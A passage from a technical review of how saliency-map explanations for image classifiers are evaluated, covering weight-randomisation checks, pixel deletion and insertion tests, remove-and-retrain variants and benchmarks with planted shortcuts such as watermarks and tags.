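Skip connections, which let the signal bypass blocks of layers, preserve even more. Binder and colleagues randomised one convolutional layer near the top of ResNet-34, which has these connections, and found that the logits of the 1,000 classes before and after were strongly correlated. Because the model had changed only a little, a saliency map that changed completely would have misrepresented it.

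These arguments show that a faithful map may change less than a noisy one, but they don't justify maps that ignore the last layer. The lake can stay blank when that layer is randomised, but the "cat" logit no longer has anything to do with cats, so there is no reason for the map of a photograph of a cat and a dog to keep favouring the cat. The arguments also don't justify a method that gives the same map for two classes in the trained network, where nothing is random. Binder and colleagues accept the basic idea of the test, but recommend using it only to find out whether randomisation affects a map at all, and never to rank the methods that pass.

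### Smoother and cheaper versions

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the test by randomising layers from the bottom up, which destroys the signal before it reaches the higher layers. Accuracy on ImageNet falls to chance after they randomise the first layer, whether they start at the top or the bottom, but the maps change more when they start at the bottom. Even guided backpropagation maps then depend noticeably on the weights.

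Their smooth version deals with the noise. Like SmoothGrad, it averages maps over $N$ noisy copies of the image, once for the trained model and once for the randomised one, and then compares the two averages:

$$q_{\text{smooth}} = \rho\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i,\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{e}_{l,i}\right)$$

Here $e_i$ is the trained model's map for noisy copy $i$, $\hat{e}_{l,i}$ is the map after randomisation reaches layer $l$, and $\rho$ is a similarity score such as SSIM. Hedström and colleagues recommend $N = 50$ because larger values change the results little. Smoothing made the gradient maps of the trained and random models more alike but hardly affected guided backpropagation. The largest gap between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise therefore accounts for some of gradients' advantage in the original test, but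 most of the gap remains.

The efficient version needs only two maps, one from the trained model and one from a fully random one, and no similarity score. It sorts the pixel scores of each map into $B$ bins, with $B = 100$ in the experiments, and computes the entropy

$$\xi(e) = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of pixels in bin $i$. Entropy is low if most pixels have similar scores and high if the scores are spread out evenly. The result is the relative increase,

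$$q_{\text{efficient}} = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

and a faithful map should give a positive value, because a random model has nothing definite to show. This avoids the bias towards noise, since a method that always prints random numbers has high entropy from the start and gains nothing. But a histogram doesn't record where the pixels are. If randomisation moved every bright pixel from the dog to the sky, the entropy would stay the same and the result would be zero, even though the map had changed completely.

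None of the ten methods ranked first in all four combinations of dataset and network. The efficient version ranked guided backpropagation above plain gradients, reversing the original order. In some settings it ranked Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad slightly below random numbers. Hedström and colleagues also scored the tests' reliability, based on whether their results stay the same under tiny disturbances and change under large ones. All three versions scored between 0.52 and 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The new versions were usually somewhat better than the original, but none is reliable enough to use for choosing a method. All ten methods showed at least some change, so they all pass if the test is treated as yes-or-no.

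### Running the test

The test is cheap enough to run on every model for which someone intends to publish maps, because the outcome depends on the network and the task. The following procedure takes account of the objections:

1. Prepare the map as people will see it, and keep a copy with the signs. If the method multiplies by the image, also compute a version without that factor.
2. Randomise all the layers at once, with several different sets of random weights, and compute the maps for the same images and classes. Confirm that the model's accuracy has fallen to chance.
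3. Before comparing two maps, divide each by the square root of its mean squared score. Dividing by the largest score, as Adebayo and colleagues did, lets a single extreme pixel change the result.
4. Compute SSIM and both rank correlations, and look at the maps as well, since a checkerboard can mislead the scores. If the maps are grainy, repeat the comparison with averages over 50 noisy copies of each image.
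5. Randomise only the last layer, and separately compute the trained model's map for a second class, preferably on images that contain both classes. A map that stays the same in both cases can't explain why the model chose one class over the other.
6. If there is time to train a second network from a different random start, compare the maps of the two trained networks. They should resemble each other more than either resembles the map of a random network. Pure noise fails this comparison, though it passes the others.
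7. Report whether the map changed, and don't rank methods by how much.

If the map stays the same, it is unsuitable for explaining what this model learned, however well it fits the object. A change shows that the map depends on the model, but the map can still be wrong. For example, a program that accidentally swapped the "cat" and "dog" maps would pass every step above, because the swapped maps depend on the trained weights just as much as the correct ones.

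## Testing whether the marked pixels affect the output

A deletion test removes pixels in the order the map ranks them, highest first, and records how the model's output changes. It would catch the swapped maps, because removing a dog from a photograph has little effect on the "cat" score. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) gave the test its usual form and paired it with an insertion test, which starts from an image stripped of detail and restores the pixels in the same order. They preferred these tests to comparing maps with boxes that people had drawn around objects. If a classifier recognises cars partly by the road, a faithful map will also highlight the road, and comparing it with a box around the car will wrongly penalise it.

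### Deletion and insertion curves

Removal usually proceeds in steps, often one patch at a time. If $x^{(s)}$ is the image after $s$ of $n$ steps, the map's result is the average output along the way,

$$\text{area} = \frac{1}{n+1} \sum_{s=0}^{n} f\big(x^{(s)}\big)$$

which approximates the area under the curve of the output. A faithful map should give a small area for deletion and a large one for insertion.

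*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) interprets an area of 0.27 under the deletion curve for an albatross photograph as meaning that about 27% of the pixels must be deleted before the classifier stops recognizing the bird. This interpretation fits a curve that stays near 1 and then drops sharply. A probability that fell steadily from 0.54 to 0 would give the same area, so the curve itself is worth checking.

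Redundant evidence causes a more basic problem. Suppose the model computes $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$, both pixels start at 1, and removal sets a pixel to 0. Deleting either pixel alone leaves the output at 1, and deleting both reduces it to 0. The curve is therefore 1, 1, 0 whichever pixel is deleted first, so the test can't distinguish a map that marks only $x_1$ from one that marks only $x_2$.

| Order of the map | Deletion curve | Area | Insertion curve | Area |
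|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.75 |
| $x_1, x_3, x_2$ | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.75 |
| $x_3, x_1, x_2$ | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.50 |

Deletion gives the last two maps the same area, although one ranks the ignored pixel first. Insertion distinguishes those two maps but not the first two. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) traces flaws in this family of tests to the assumption that input features can be decoupled.

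### Choices that decide the result

A pixel removed from an image has to be replaced with something. Petsiuk and colleagues started the insertion test from a blurred image, because a classifier may label an oval region restored on a plain canvas as a balloon. In the deletion test, they replaced pixels with a constant colour, because a good classifier can infer the content of a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

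*Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) measured how much such choices matter by ranking the same maps in 40 setups on 100 ImageNet photographs. The setups combined five kinds of replacement, four patch sizes and two versions of ResNet-50. Removing the most salient patches first produced 17 different rankings, and removing the least salient first produced 23, so anyone who wants to promote a method can look for a setup that favours it.

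To compare the setups, they removed patches at random and recorded the area. What replaced the patches had the largest effect, with a spread of 0.188, followed by the number of patches (0.074), the model (0.055) and the shape of the patches (0.037). Human judgement is a poor guide to how a replacement will affect a model. One of the two ResNet-50s recognised objects confidently among many blank patches because it had learned to ignore them in training, while the other quickly lost confidence. Filling the gaps with pieces of real training photographs did more harm than one might expect, since the pieces conflicted with the rest of the picture.

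The result also depends on which output the tester measures. Deletion curves usually show the probability of a class, which falls if deleting pixels raises the logit of another class. The class's own logit avoids this problem, but it has no fixed range, so it is harder to average over images. If the model misclassified the photograph, the tester also has to decide whether to track the predicted class or the correct one.

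The best-performing saliency method in a pixel-removal test can change with the number of pixels removed. In tests on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) reports that integrated gradients lowered the score by far the fastest at first, but the decline later stalled. In one photograph of a dog, replacing the marked pixels, 10% of the image, removed most of the score, but the dog was still visible and the picture looked almost intact. This resembles an adversarial example, an image with a tiny change chosen to fool the model.

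### Removing and retraining

The main objection to these tests is that a photograph with pixels removed is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may drop even if those pixels held no evidence. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, which shows that most of the information had survived and that most of the drop came from the unfamiliar input.

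Their remedy, ROAR (remove and retrain), makes the damage familiar:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked share of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the damaged training images, and repeat this five times.
4. Measure accuracy on the damaged test images. The lower it is, the better the map.

For 90% removal on ImageNet, the results were:

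| Ranking of the pixels | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.53% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad with squared gradients | 11.09% |
| VarGrad (variance of the noisy gradients) | 10.41% |

Three popular maps did worse than random numbers, and the pattern held on photographs of food and birds. This is partly because Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels from most positive to most negative, so a pixel with a strongly negative slope counted as the least important. Ranking by squared scores, which gives the same order as ranking by absolute value, put all three maps slightly ahead of random. "No better than random" is therefore fair for the signed rankings but a little harsh for the absolute maps that people usually see.

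ROAR also has a serious limit, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, because it tests a retrained network instead of the one the map was meant to explain. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that ROAR is more a test of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset. For example, a faithful map of the classifier that recognised horses by a source tag marks the tag. If someone removes the tag and retrains, the new network can learn to recognise the horse, so accuracy hardly falls and the faithful map scores poorly. A large drop in accuracy is reasonable evidence that the removed pixels were informative, but the absence of a drop proves little.

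Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, which they revised in 2026, construct a minimal case with two pixels, each black or white at random, where the label depends only on the first. Suppose some models use the first pixel and others the second. A faithful map marks whichever pixel its model uses. A map that always marks the first pixel contains no information about the model, yet ROAR prefers it, because removing the first pixel always destroys the label. (DiffROAR, a variant that compares the top and bottom of a ranking, appears in the next section.)

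### What the shape of the hole reveals

Retraining creates another problem, which *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) had already described: the new network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. For example, in a task where the class is whether an object is on the left or the right, a good map marks the object, and removing the marked pixels leaves a hole where the object was. The retrained network can infer the class from the hole's position and lose no accuracy, so a correct map fails the test.

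Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that this happens with real images. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using only black-and-white masks that showed which pixels a map had selected. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full pictures.

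Their analysis uses mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For the damaged image $x'$, the class $C$ and the mask $M$,

$$I(x'; C) = I(x'; C \mid M) + I(M; C) - I(M; C \mid x')$$

The left side determines the accuracy that retraining can reach. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask. The last term can cancel the second only if the mask is hard to recover from the image. Filling the masked pixels with a constant colour makes the mask easy to recover, so the second term is not cancelled.

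Rong and colleagues therefore fill each missing pixel from its neighbours:

$$x_{ij} = \frac{1}{6} \sum_{\text{direct}} x_{kl} + \frac{1}{12} \sum_{\text{diagonal}} x_{kl} + \text{noise}$$

Each sum includes the pixel's four direct and four diagonal neighbours. If any neighbours are missing too, the equations form a system that a computer can solve quickly. The noise prevents exact averages from being used to detect filled pixels.

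When removed pixels were filled with a constant colour, eight map methods were ranked in two ways, by removing the most salient pixels first and by removing the least salient first. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.01, which rose to 0.61 with the new filling. The new filling also made retraining unnecessary, since the rankings with and without retraining had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders of removal. Rong and colleagues call the version without retraining ROAD (remove and debias). It tests the original model and took 33 seconds per map method, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR.

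ROAD still favours smooth maps. Song and colleagues blurred a range of maps, which can't add information about the model, and repeated ROAR and ROAD on three datasets. Blurring lowered the average accuracy, which counts as a better result, in 76 of 81 comparisons for ROAR and 78 of 81 for ROAD. The shape of the removed area can by itself have a large effect on accuracy. On a set of bird photographs, retrained networks reached 62% accuracy when a random 90% of the pixels were removed, but only 5% when a single random rectangle of the same area was removed. Removing scattered pixels does little damage because neighbouring pixels are so similar. Rong and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.89 between adjacent pixels on CIFAR-10.

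This casts some doubt on the success of squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad in ROAR. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two maps removed whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) gives a similar hint, since smoothing its own map was enough to bring it level with Grad-CAM in ROAR. Smooth maps may also be better for a good reason, because objects occupy connected regions. Telling the two explanations apart requires a control as smooth as the map.

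### Removing patches inside a transformer

Vision transformers offer a way out of choosing a colour. Their patches interact only through attention, so the tester can leave a patch out of the calculation. If $R$ is the set of removed patches, the attention weights become

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \notin R} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})} \quad \text{for } j \notin R$$

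and zero for every removed patch. The remaining weights still add up to 1, and nothing takes the missing patch's place.

Blücher and colleagues compared this attention masking with their most realistic replacement method, a diffusion model that fills the gaps with plausible content. The two had very similar effects on a transformer's confidence and even on its internal representations, which is encouraging because the methods work so differently. However, attention masking can't test regions smaller than a patch, and a transformer trained only on complete images may still produce odd outputs when many patches are missing.

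### Comparing both ends of the ranking

If a replacement destroys the model's confidence at once, every map gets a small deletion area and the test can't separate them. Let $r$ be the area for a random order, with the output between 0 and 1. Removing the most salient patches first can improve on the random order by at most $r$, and removing the least salient first by at most $1 - r$. Blücher and colleagues combine the two in the symmetric relevance gain:

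$$\mathrm{SRG} = \text{area}_{\text{least first}} - \text{area}_{\text{most first}}$$

The random area cancels out, and a random map scores zero on average. If insertion and deletion use the same replacement, removing the least salient patches first produces the same images as insertion in reverse order, so the gain equals the insertion area minus the deletion area. For the three maps of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ in the table above, the gain is 0.25, 0 and −0.25, a sensible order that neither test gave alone.

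In the 40 setups, the gain produced only 7 different rankings, which differed only in how they ordered neighbouring, low-ranked maps. With 25 patches per image, layer-wise relevance propagation scored 0.35, gradients 0.25, integrated gradients 0.23 and gradient times input 0.05. Shapley values computed by removing patches scored 0.47 when they used the same replacement as the test, and 0.40 with the replacement that gave the lowest score. They also needed far more computation.

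The ranking that the setups agree on could still be wrong, because the subtraction wouldn't remove a bias shared by all 40, such as a preference for smooth maps. Averaging scores over 25 large patches also hides most of the fine detail in a gradient map, so the result applies to regions and is only weak evidence about single pixels.

### Seven maps of breast MRI

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, from September 2026, shows the effect of these choices in a medical setting. It uses 1,022 MRI samples, each showing one breast and labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. The researchers trained a vision transformer on 792 samples and tested the maps on 116, with no patient in more than one group. They compared seven methods, including two not described earlier. Grad-SAM weights attention by class gradients, and GMAR is a form of rollout that weights each head's attention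 in the same way.

They removed patches by filling them with black, white, or the darkest value in the image, or by masking them in the model's attention. The "black" and "white" values were ten standard deviations from the average brightness, outside the range of any test image. The table gives the areas under the model's confidence curves, averaged over the three classes.

| Map | Deletion, black | Deletion, white | Deletion, darkest value | Deletion, attention masking | Insertion, attention masking |
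|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 | 0.505 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 | 0.637 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 | 0.621 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 | 0.583 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 | 0.525 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.412 or 0.445 | 0.531 |
| Last-layer attention | – | – | – | 0.407 | 0.562 |
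| Attention rollout | – | – | – | 0.413 | 0.565 |

(The paper prints two different values for GMAR with attention masking.)

With black patches, Grad-CAM scored 0.347 and a random map 0.355, and their 95% intervals overlapped. With attention masking, the scores were 0.336 and 0.512, and the intervals were far apart. The maps were the same in both tests, but black patches left no room for their scores to differ. A model that gave every ruined image the same three probabilities would average 0.333, because the probabilities add up to 1, and random black patches came close to that.

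Replacing patches with black made all maps look like random ones, but the results don't support the researchers' broader conclusion that any fixed value does this. Replacing patches with the image's darkest value separated Grad-CAM from random by 0.153, nearly as much as attention masking did. The impossible brightness of the black patches seems to have been the main problem. The researchers also stress that the order of the top two methods changed with the replacement. Those two differ by at most 0.010 in the deletion columns, well within the intervals, so the data don't show which is better.

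Part of the advantage of Grad-CAM and gradient-weighted rollout comes from using the class, which last-layer attention and attention rollout ignore. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers took absolute gradients and averaged each gradient method's maps over the classes. The deletion area then rose from 0.336 to 0.475 for Grad-CAM, worse than for either attention map, and from 0.336 to 0.409 for gradient-weighted rollout. Averaging also mixes positive with negative evidence, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

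The classifier was right only 57% of the time. This doesn't invalidate the test, because a saliency map should be faithful to an inaccurate model too. But if a model's confidence starts low, it has less room to fall when the marked pixels are changed. The ranking also may not hold for a more accurate model.

### Maps that search for a good result

Other recent comparisons give little reason to trust a single ranking. Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025) tested maps across methods and metrics in *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*. They concluded that existing evaluations rest on implicit assumptions and don't compare maps fairly.

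A newer family of methods uses the test itself to build maps. A greedy search tries each region, keeps the one whose insertion and removal affect the output most, and repeats this with the rest. *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the number of model evaluations grow in proportion to the number of regions instead of roughly its square. Its maps score better on insertion and deletion than those from all the methods without greedy search, for image classifiers and for models that locate objects or write captions. Methods that optimise nearly the same quantity as the test measures should score well on it, so this result is little evidence that their maps would also score well if regions were removed in another way.

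*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) recommends also running the removal test with pixels removed in random order and in the best order found by search. A deletion area of 0.3 is impressive if the random order gives 0.5 and the best order found gives 0.28, but much less so if the best order found gives 0.05.

### A protocol for removal tests

1. Before looking at any results, fix the class, the choice of logit or probability, the patch size and the share of the image to remove. Use the same patches for every map.
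2. Remove patches in at least two ways that differ in kind. For a transformer, attention masking and filling from neighbours are a good pair. For a convolutional network, use the average colour and filling from neighbours. Keep every replacement within the range of real images.
3. Run a random order first. If confidence collapses almost immediately, choose a gentler replacement.
4. Add a control that is as smooth as the map, such as the same method's map for a different image. A map that beats scattered random patches but not this control may owe its result to the shape of the holes. If there is enough computing time, add a searched order as the best case.
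5. Remove the most salient patches first, then the least salient first, and report both curves along with the difference in area.
6. Compare class-specific maps with each other, and keep maps that ignore the class in a separate comparison.
7. For each image, subtract the control's area from the map's, and give a 95% interval for the average difference. Separate intervals for each map are less informative, since some images are hard for every map. If patients contributed several images, resample patients when computing the interval.
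8. If a map beats the controls with one replacement and not with another, report both results and don't call the map faithful on the strength of the better one.

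## Testing maps on models whose reasons are known

Removal tests can't show which map is right, because nobody knows in full what an ordinary ImageNet classifier relies on. Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting a feature in the training images, such as a hospital tag on every X-ray of a young child. They then check from the model's outputs whether it uses the feature, and see whether the maps mark it.

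The check on the model is essential, because a network may ignore a planted feature if something else predicts the label equally well. In their 2022 study of unknown shortcuts, Adebayo and colleagues took images without the planted feature that the model did not assign to the feature's class $c$. They added the feature and counted how many images moved to that class:

$$\text{score} = P\big(f(x + \text{feature}) = c \,\big|\, f(x) \ne c\big)$$

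A model counted as relying on the shortcut if the score was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every class and every planted feature.

### A digit that may be in either half

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, built a dataset called BlockMNIST, in which each image is a stack of two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels. One block holds a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The other holds a square pattern of lines unrelated to the label. The digit is on top in half the images and at the bottom in the rest.

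Networks trained on these images were right 99.99% of the time, and blacking out the pattern changed almost none of their answers. Yet the gradient maps of a ResNet-18 and a fully connected network highlighted both the digit and the pattern. Shah and colleagues suspected that the maps highlighted the pattern because the digit appears in that position in other images, an effect they call feature leakage. When they trained new networks on images with the digit always in the top block, the gradient maps highlighted only the digit.

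A simplified version of the data shows how leakage arises. Each "image" is a list of ten numbers. One of the first five, chosen at random, equals the label (+1 or −1), and the other nine are 0. A model that adds up the first five numbers is always right, but its gradient is 1 at all five positions for every image, even though four of them hold 0. Shah and colleagues prove that the same can happen in a very wide network with one hidden layer. If its training converges, it reaches a classifier that separates the classes by the widest possible margin, and at least one such classifier has equally large gradients at every position that can hold the signal. In an experiment, a network with 10,000 hidden units matched the theorem's prediction.

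The gradient correctly measures the answer's sensitivity to the other block, since writing a digit there would change the answer. It is a mistake, though, to read the map as showing where the evidence lay in this particular image.

Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered within a set limit to fool it, removed the leakage. The gradient maps of such networks marked the digit alone. The ten-number example suggests why. If an opponent may change each number by up to 0.35, five changes can add up to 1.75, enough to overturn a signal of 1. The model that simply adds the numbers is therefore easy to fool. A safer model first passes each number through

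$$h(v) = \operatorname{sign}(v)\,\max(0,\ |v| - 0.35)$$

The opponent can then shrink the signal to 0.30 but can't make the empty positions contribute. Because $h$ is flat around zero, the gradient at the empty positions is zero too.

For photographs, where nobody knows the right answer, Shah and colleagues compared the two ends of the gradient ranking. They trained one new network on images that kept only the top $k$ per cent of the pixels and another on images that kept only the bottom $k$ per cent:

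$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}_{\text{top } k} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{bottom } k}$$

For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the difference was negative whenever $k$ was below 40%, meaning that the pixels with the steepest slopes were less useful for classification than those with the flattest. On photographs of house numbers, the difference was positive for a small fully connected network, and on Fashion-MNIST it was about the same as for a random ranking. Adversarially trained networks did well on all four datasets.

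DiffROAR shares the weaknesses of ROAR, so BlockMNIST is the better evidence. Adversarial training also produces a different model, so it doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing one.

### A network that can't see the bottom of the image

Taimeskhanov and colleagues built a network that can't use part of the image. They started from VGG-16, removed its last pooling layer and fixed at zero all the weights that connect the bottom nine of the 14 rows of cells to the dense layers. The cells in the fifth row still respond to pixels well below their own position, so the network can use everything down to pixel row 170. The remaining 54 rows, 24% of the image, can't affect the output. The network still chose the right ImageNet class 66.5% of the time, against 71.5% for the same design without the weights fixed at zero.

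They made 100 test images by joining the upper part of one animal photograph to the lower part of another of the same species, and 100 more with an image generator that drew one animal on top of another. For each map $M$ they divided the norm of the scores in the unseen rows by the norm of all the scores:

$$\mu = \frac{\lVert M_{\text{unseen}} \rVert}{\lVert M \rVert}$$

A map with the same score everywhere would have $\mu = \sqrt{0.24} = 0.49$.

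| Map | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Score-CAM | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Opti-CAM | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| HiResCAM | 0 | 0 |

All these methods combine the feature maps of an inner layer, and all except HiResCAM give each feature map a single weight for the whole grid. A feature map that matters at the top of the image therefore also adds to the scores at the bottom. Eigen-CAM did slightly worse than a map that gives every pixel the same score. Grad-CAM did much better, but its $\mu$ of 0.23 still means that about 5% of the map's total squared score lies on pixels that can't matter.

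HiResCAM's result of zero is less impressive than it looks because the experiment penalizes false marks but not evidence that a map leaves out. Its maps were blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although only the bottom 24% could not affect the answer. Evidence from the strip in between can affect the answer, but the map assigns it to cells higher up.

### Rules that involve several objects

In both experiments the answer depended on one region. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, also varied the rule that set the label. Their images are black squares of 64 by 64 pixels with up to three white objects in random places: a letter A or B, a large box and a small box. Under a simple rule, for example, the label is 1 whenever the large box is present. Under a complex rule, the label depends on the large box if the small box is present, and on the letter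 otherwise. They trained a network for each of two simple and five complex rules, and confirmed that each network followed its rule on new images of every combination of objects.

A map succeeded if more than half of its total score fell on the objects that decided the label. Under the simple rules, most methods succeeded on average, including integrated gradients and most versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, but gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation did not. Adding irrelevant objects to the image shifted score away from the relevant one, even though the rule hadn't changed.

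Every method did worse under the complex rules. The best ones only just reached the halfway mark on average, and for some combinations of objects the maps put more of their score on irrelevant objects than on relevant ones. In Kim and colleagues' examples, integrated gradients highlights nearly every object whatever the rule, so someone who saw only these maps couldn't tell which rule the network was following. Adversarial training helped gradients and SmoothGrad under the simple rules, but all methods still did worse under the complex ones.

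The black background probably inflates the scores of integrated gradients. With a black baseline, black pixels automatically score zero, while a gradient map can also mark empty places where an object might have been. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst results were far below the halfway mark, even under simple rules. The complex rules also raise a problem that no better method can solve, because if the absence of the small box is part of the reason for an answer, there are no pixels to mark.

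### Shortcuts that the user doesn't know about

In the tests so far, the experimenters knew where the map should be bright. Someone inspecting a real model usually doesn't know this, and Adebayo and colleagues designed their 2022 study around that situation. They added a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of one class in sets of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. They then compared models that relied on the added feature with normal models.

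When an image contained the tag, the shortcut models' maps resembled an ideal map that marks only the tag, as did the maps of models that ignored the tag. The table gives the SSIM with the ideal map, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Images | Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | Shortcut | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands | Normal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
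| Knees | Shortcut | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knees | Normal | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dogs | Shortcut | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs | Normal | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the normal model's gradient map matched the ideal shortcut map better than the shortcut model's did. A map that highlights the tag is therefore poor evidence that the model uses it. The maps were even less useful for the blurred background, since none reliably showed that a model depended on it, even when the tester knew what to look for.

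Adebayo and colleagues tested two other kinds of explanation. A concept test measures how much a class depends on a feature that the user names and illustrates with examples. It detected the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them, but not the blur. If the user tested only medical concepts, the results for shortcut and normal models were statistically indistinguishable. The other kind ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. For a shortcut model, more of the top-ranked images contained the planted feature, even if it was blur, but only when the test image contained it too.

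The 200 people in the user study rated whether they would recommend a model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Without a warning, the median rating of the shortcut models was 4 among people who saw no explanation and 3 among those who saw any of the three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the models. Among people warned about possible shortcuts, the median was 2 with concept tests and still 3 with saliency maps.

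Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied the same year in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objecting first to the similarity scores. In a toy task with a planted stripe, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure used in the table above, barely below the 1.000 of perfect maps. They then asked whether people were overlooking information about the shortcut in the maps. For each of three planted features, they trained 100 shortcut models and 100 normal ones on simple pictures of shapes. They trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart using maps from 70 models of each kind, then tested it on maps from the other 60 models.

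With integrated gradients, this classifier was right 72–83% of the time on one dataset and at least 98% on the other. On the second dataset, it did almost as well with images that lacked the planted feature and came from other classes. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that the maps hold a lot of information about shortcuts, often in a form people can't see.

This result is evidence that the maps contain some information, but it doesn't solve the user's problem. The classifier learned from 70 models with the exact shortcut it was meant to detect, and anyone who can train such models already knows the shortcut. It also succeeded on unrelated images, which suggests that it picked up some general difference between the two groups of networks. That difference needn't reveal what the shortcut is or where it is.

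### Watermarks that carried no information

The false alarms matter most for the best-known success of saliency maps, the horse pictures with a source tag. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether a map marks a watermark because the model learned to use it. They prepared three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs. In the first, a pale, translucent watermark appears on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so a model can use it as a shortcut. In the second, it appears on half the pictures of each animal, and in the third there is no watermark. They trained 25 small convolutional networks on each version, using five splits of the data and five random starts.

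The table reports the AUROC, the chance that a model gives a random dog picture a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Watermarks in training | Tested with watermarks mostly on dogs | Tested with watermarks on half of each | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| On half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

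The first row shows a model that relies on the shortcut and performs worse when the shortcut stops working. The second row shows models that perform equally well wherever the watermarks are.

Clark and colleagues then computed five kinds of map for every test image, with and without the watermark, and divided the average score inside the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was about 1 without the watermark and about 2 with it, for all three kinds of model. The watermark's presence explained between 45% and 67% of the variance in the ratio, depending on the method. Its role in training, as a shortcut or as an uninformative feature, explained 2% or 3%. They conclude that the maps mostly reflect how conspicuous a feature is, largely regardless of the model.

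The 3% figure is sound, but it covers only the comparison between those two kinds of model. When the models that had never seen a watermark are included, the training data explain between 8% and 31% of the variance. The maps therefore depend somewhat on the model, but this doesn't help with finding shortcuts, because the maps highlighted the watermark most strongly for the models that had never seen one.

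It is also unclear whether those marks are false. The bottom row of the table shows that unfamiliar watermarks made these models less accurate, so the watermarks did affect the output, and a faithful map should show that. Clark and colleagues compared the maps with the watermark's role in training, not with how much the output changed when they added it to each picture. The first two rows are harder to dismiss. One group of models depended heavily on where the watermarks were and the other hardly at all, yet their maps were nearly the same.

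Part of the similarity may arise because Clark and colleagues took absolute values and averaged them over the colours. Suppose ten watermark pixels each score +1 for "dog" in a shortcut model, while in a model from the other group five score +1 and five score −1. The average absolute score is 1 in both models, but the signed totals are 10 and 0. The result applies to maps as people usually see them, but signed totals might separate the two groups better.

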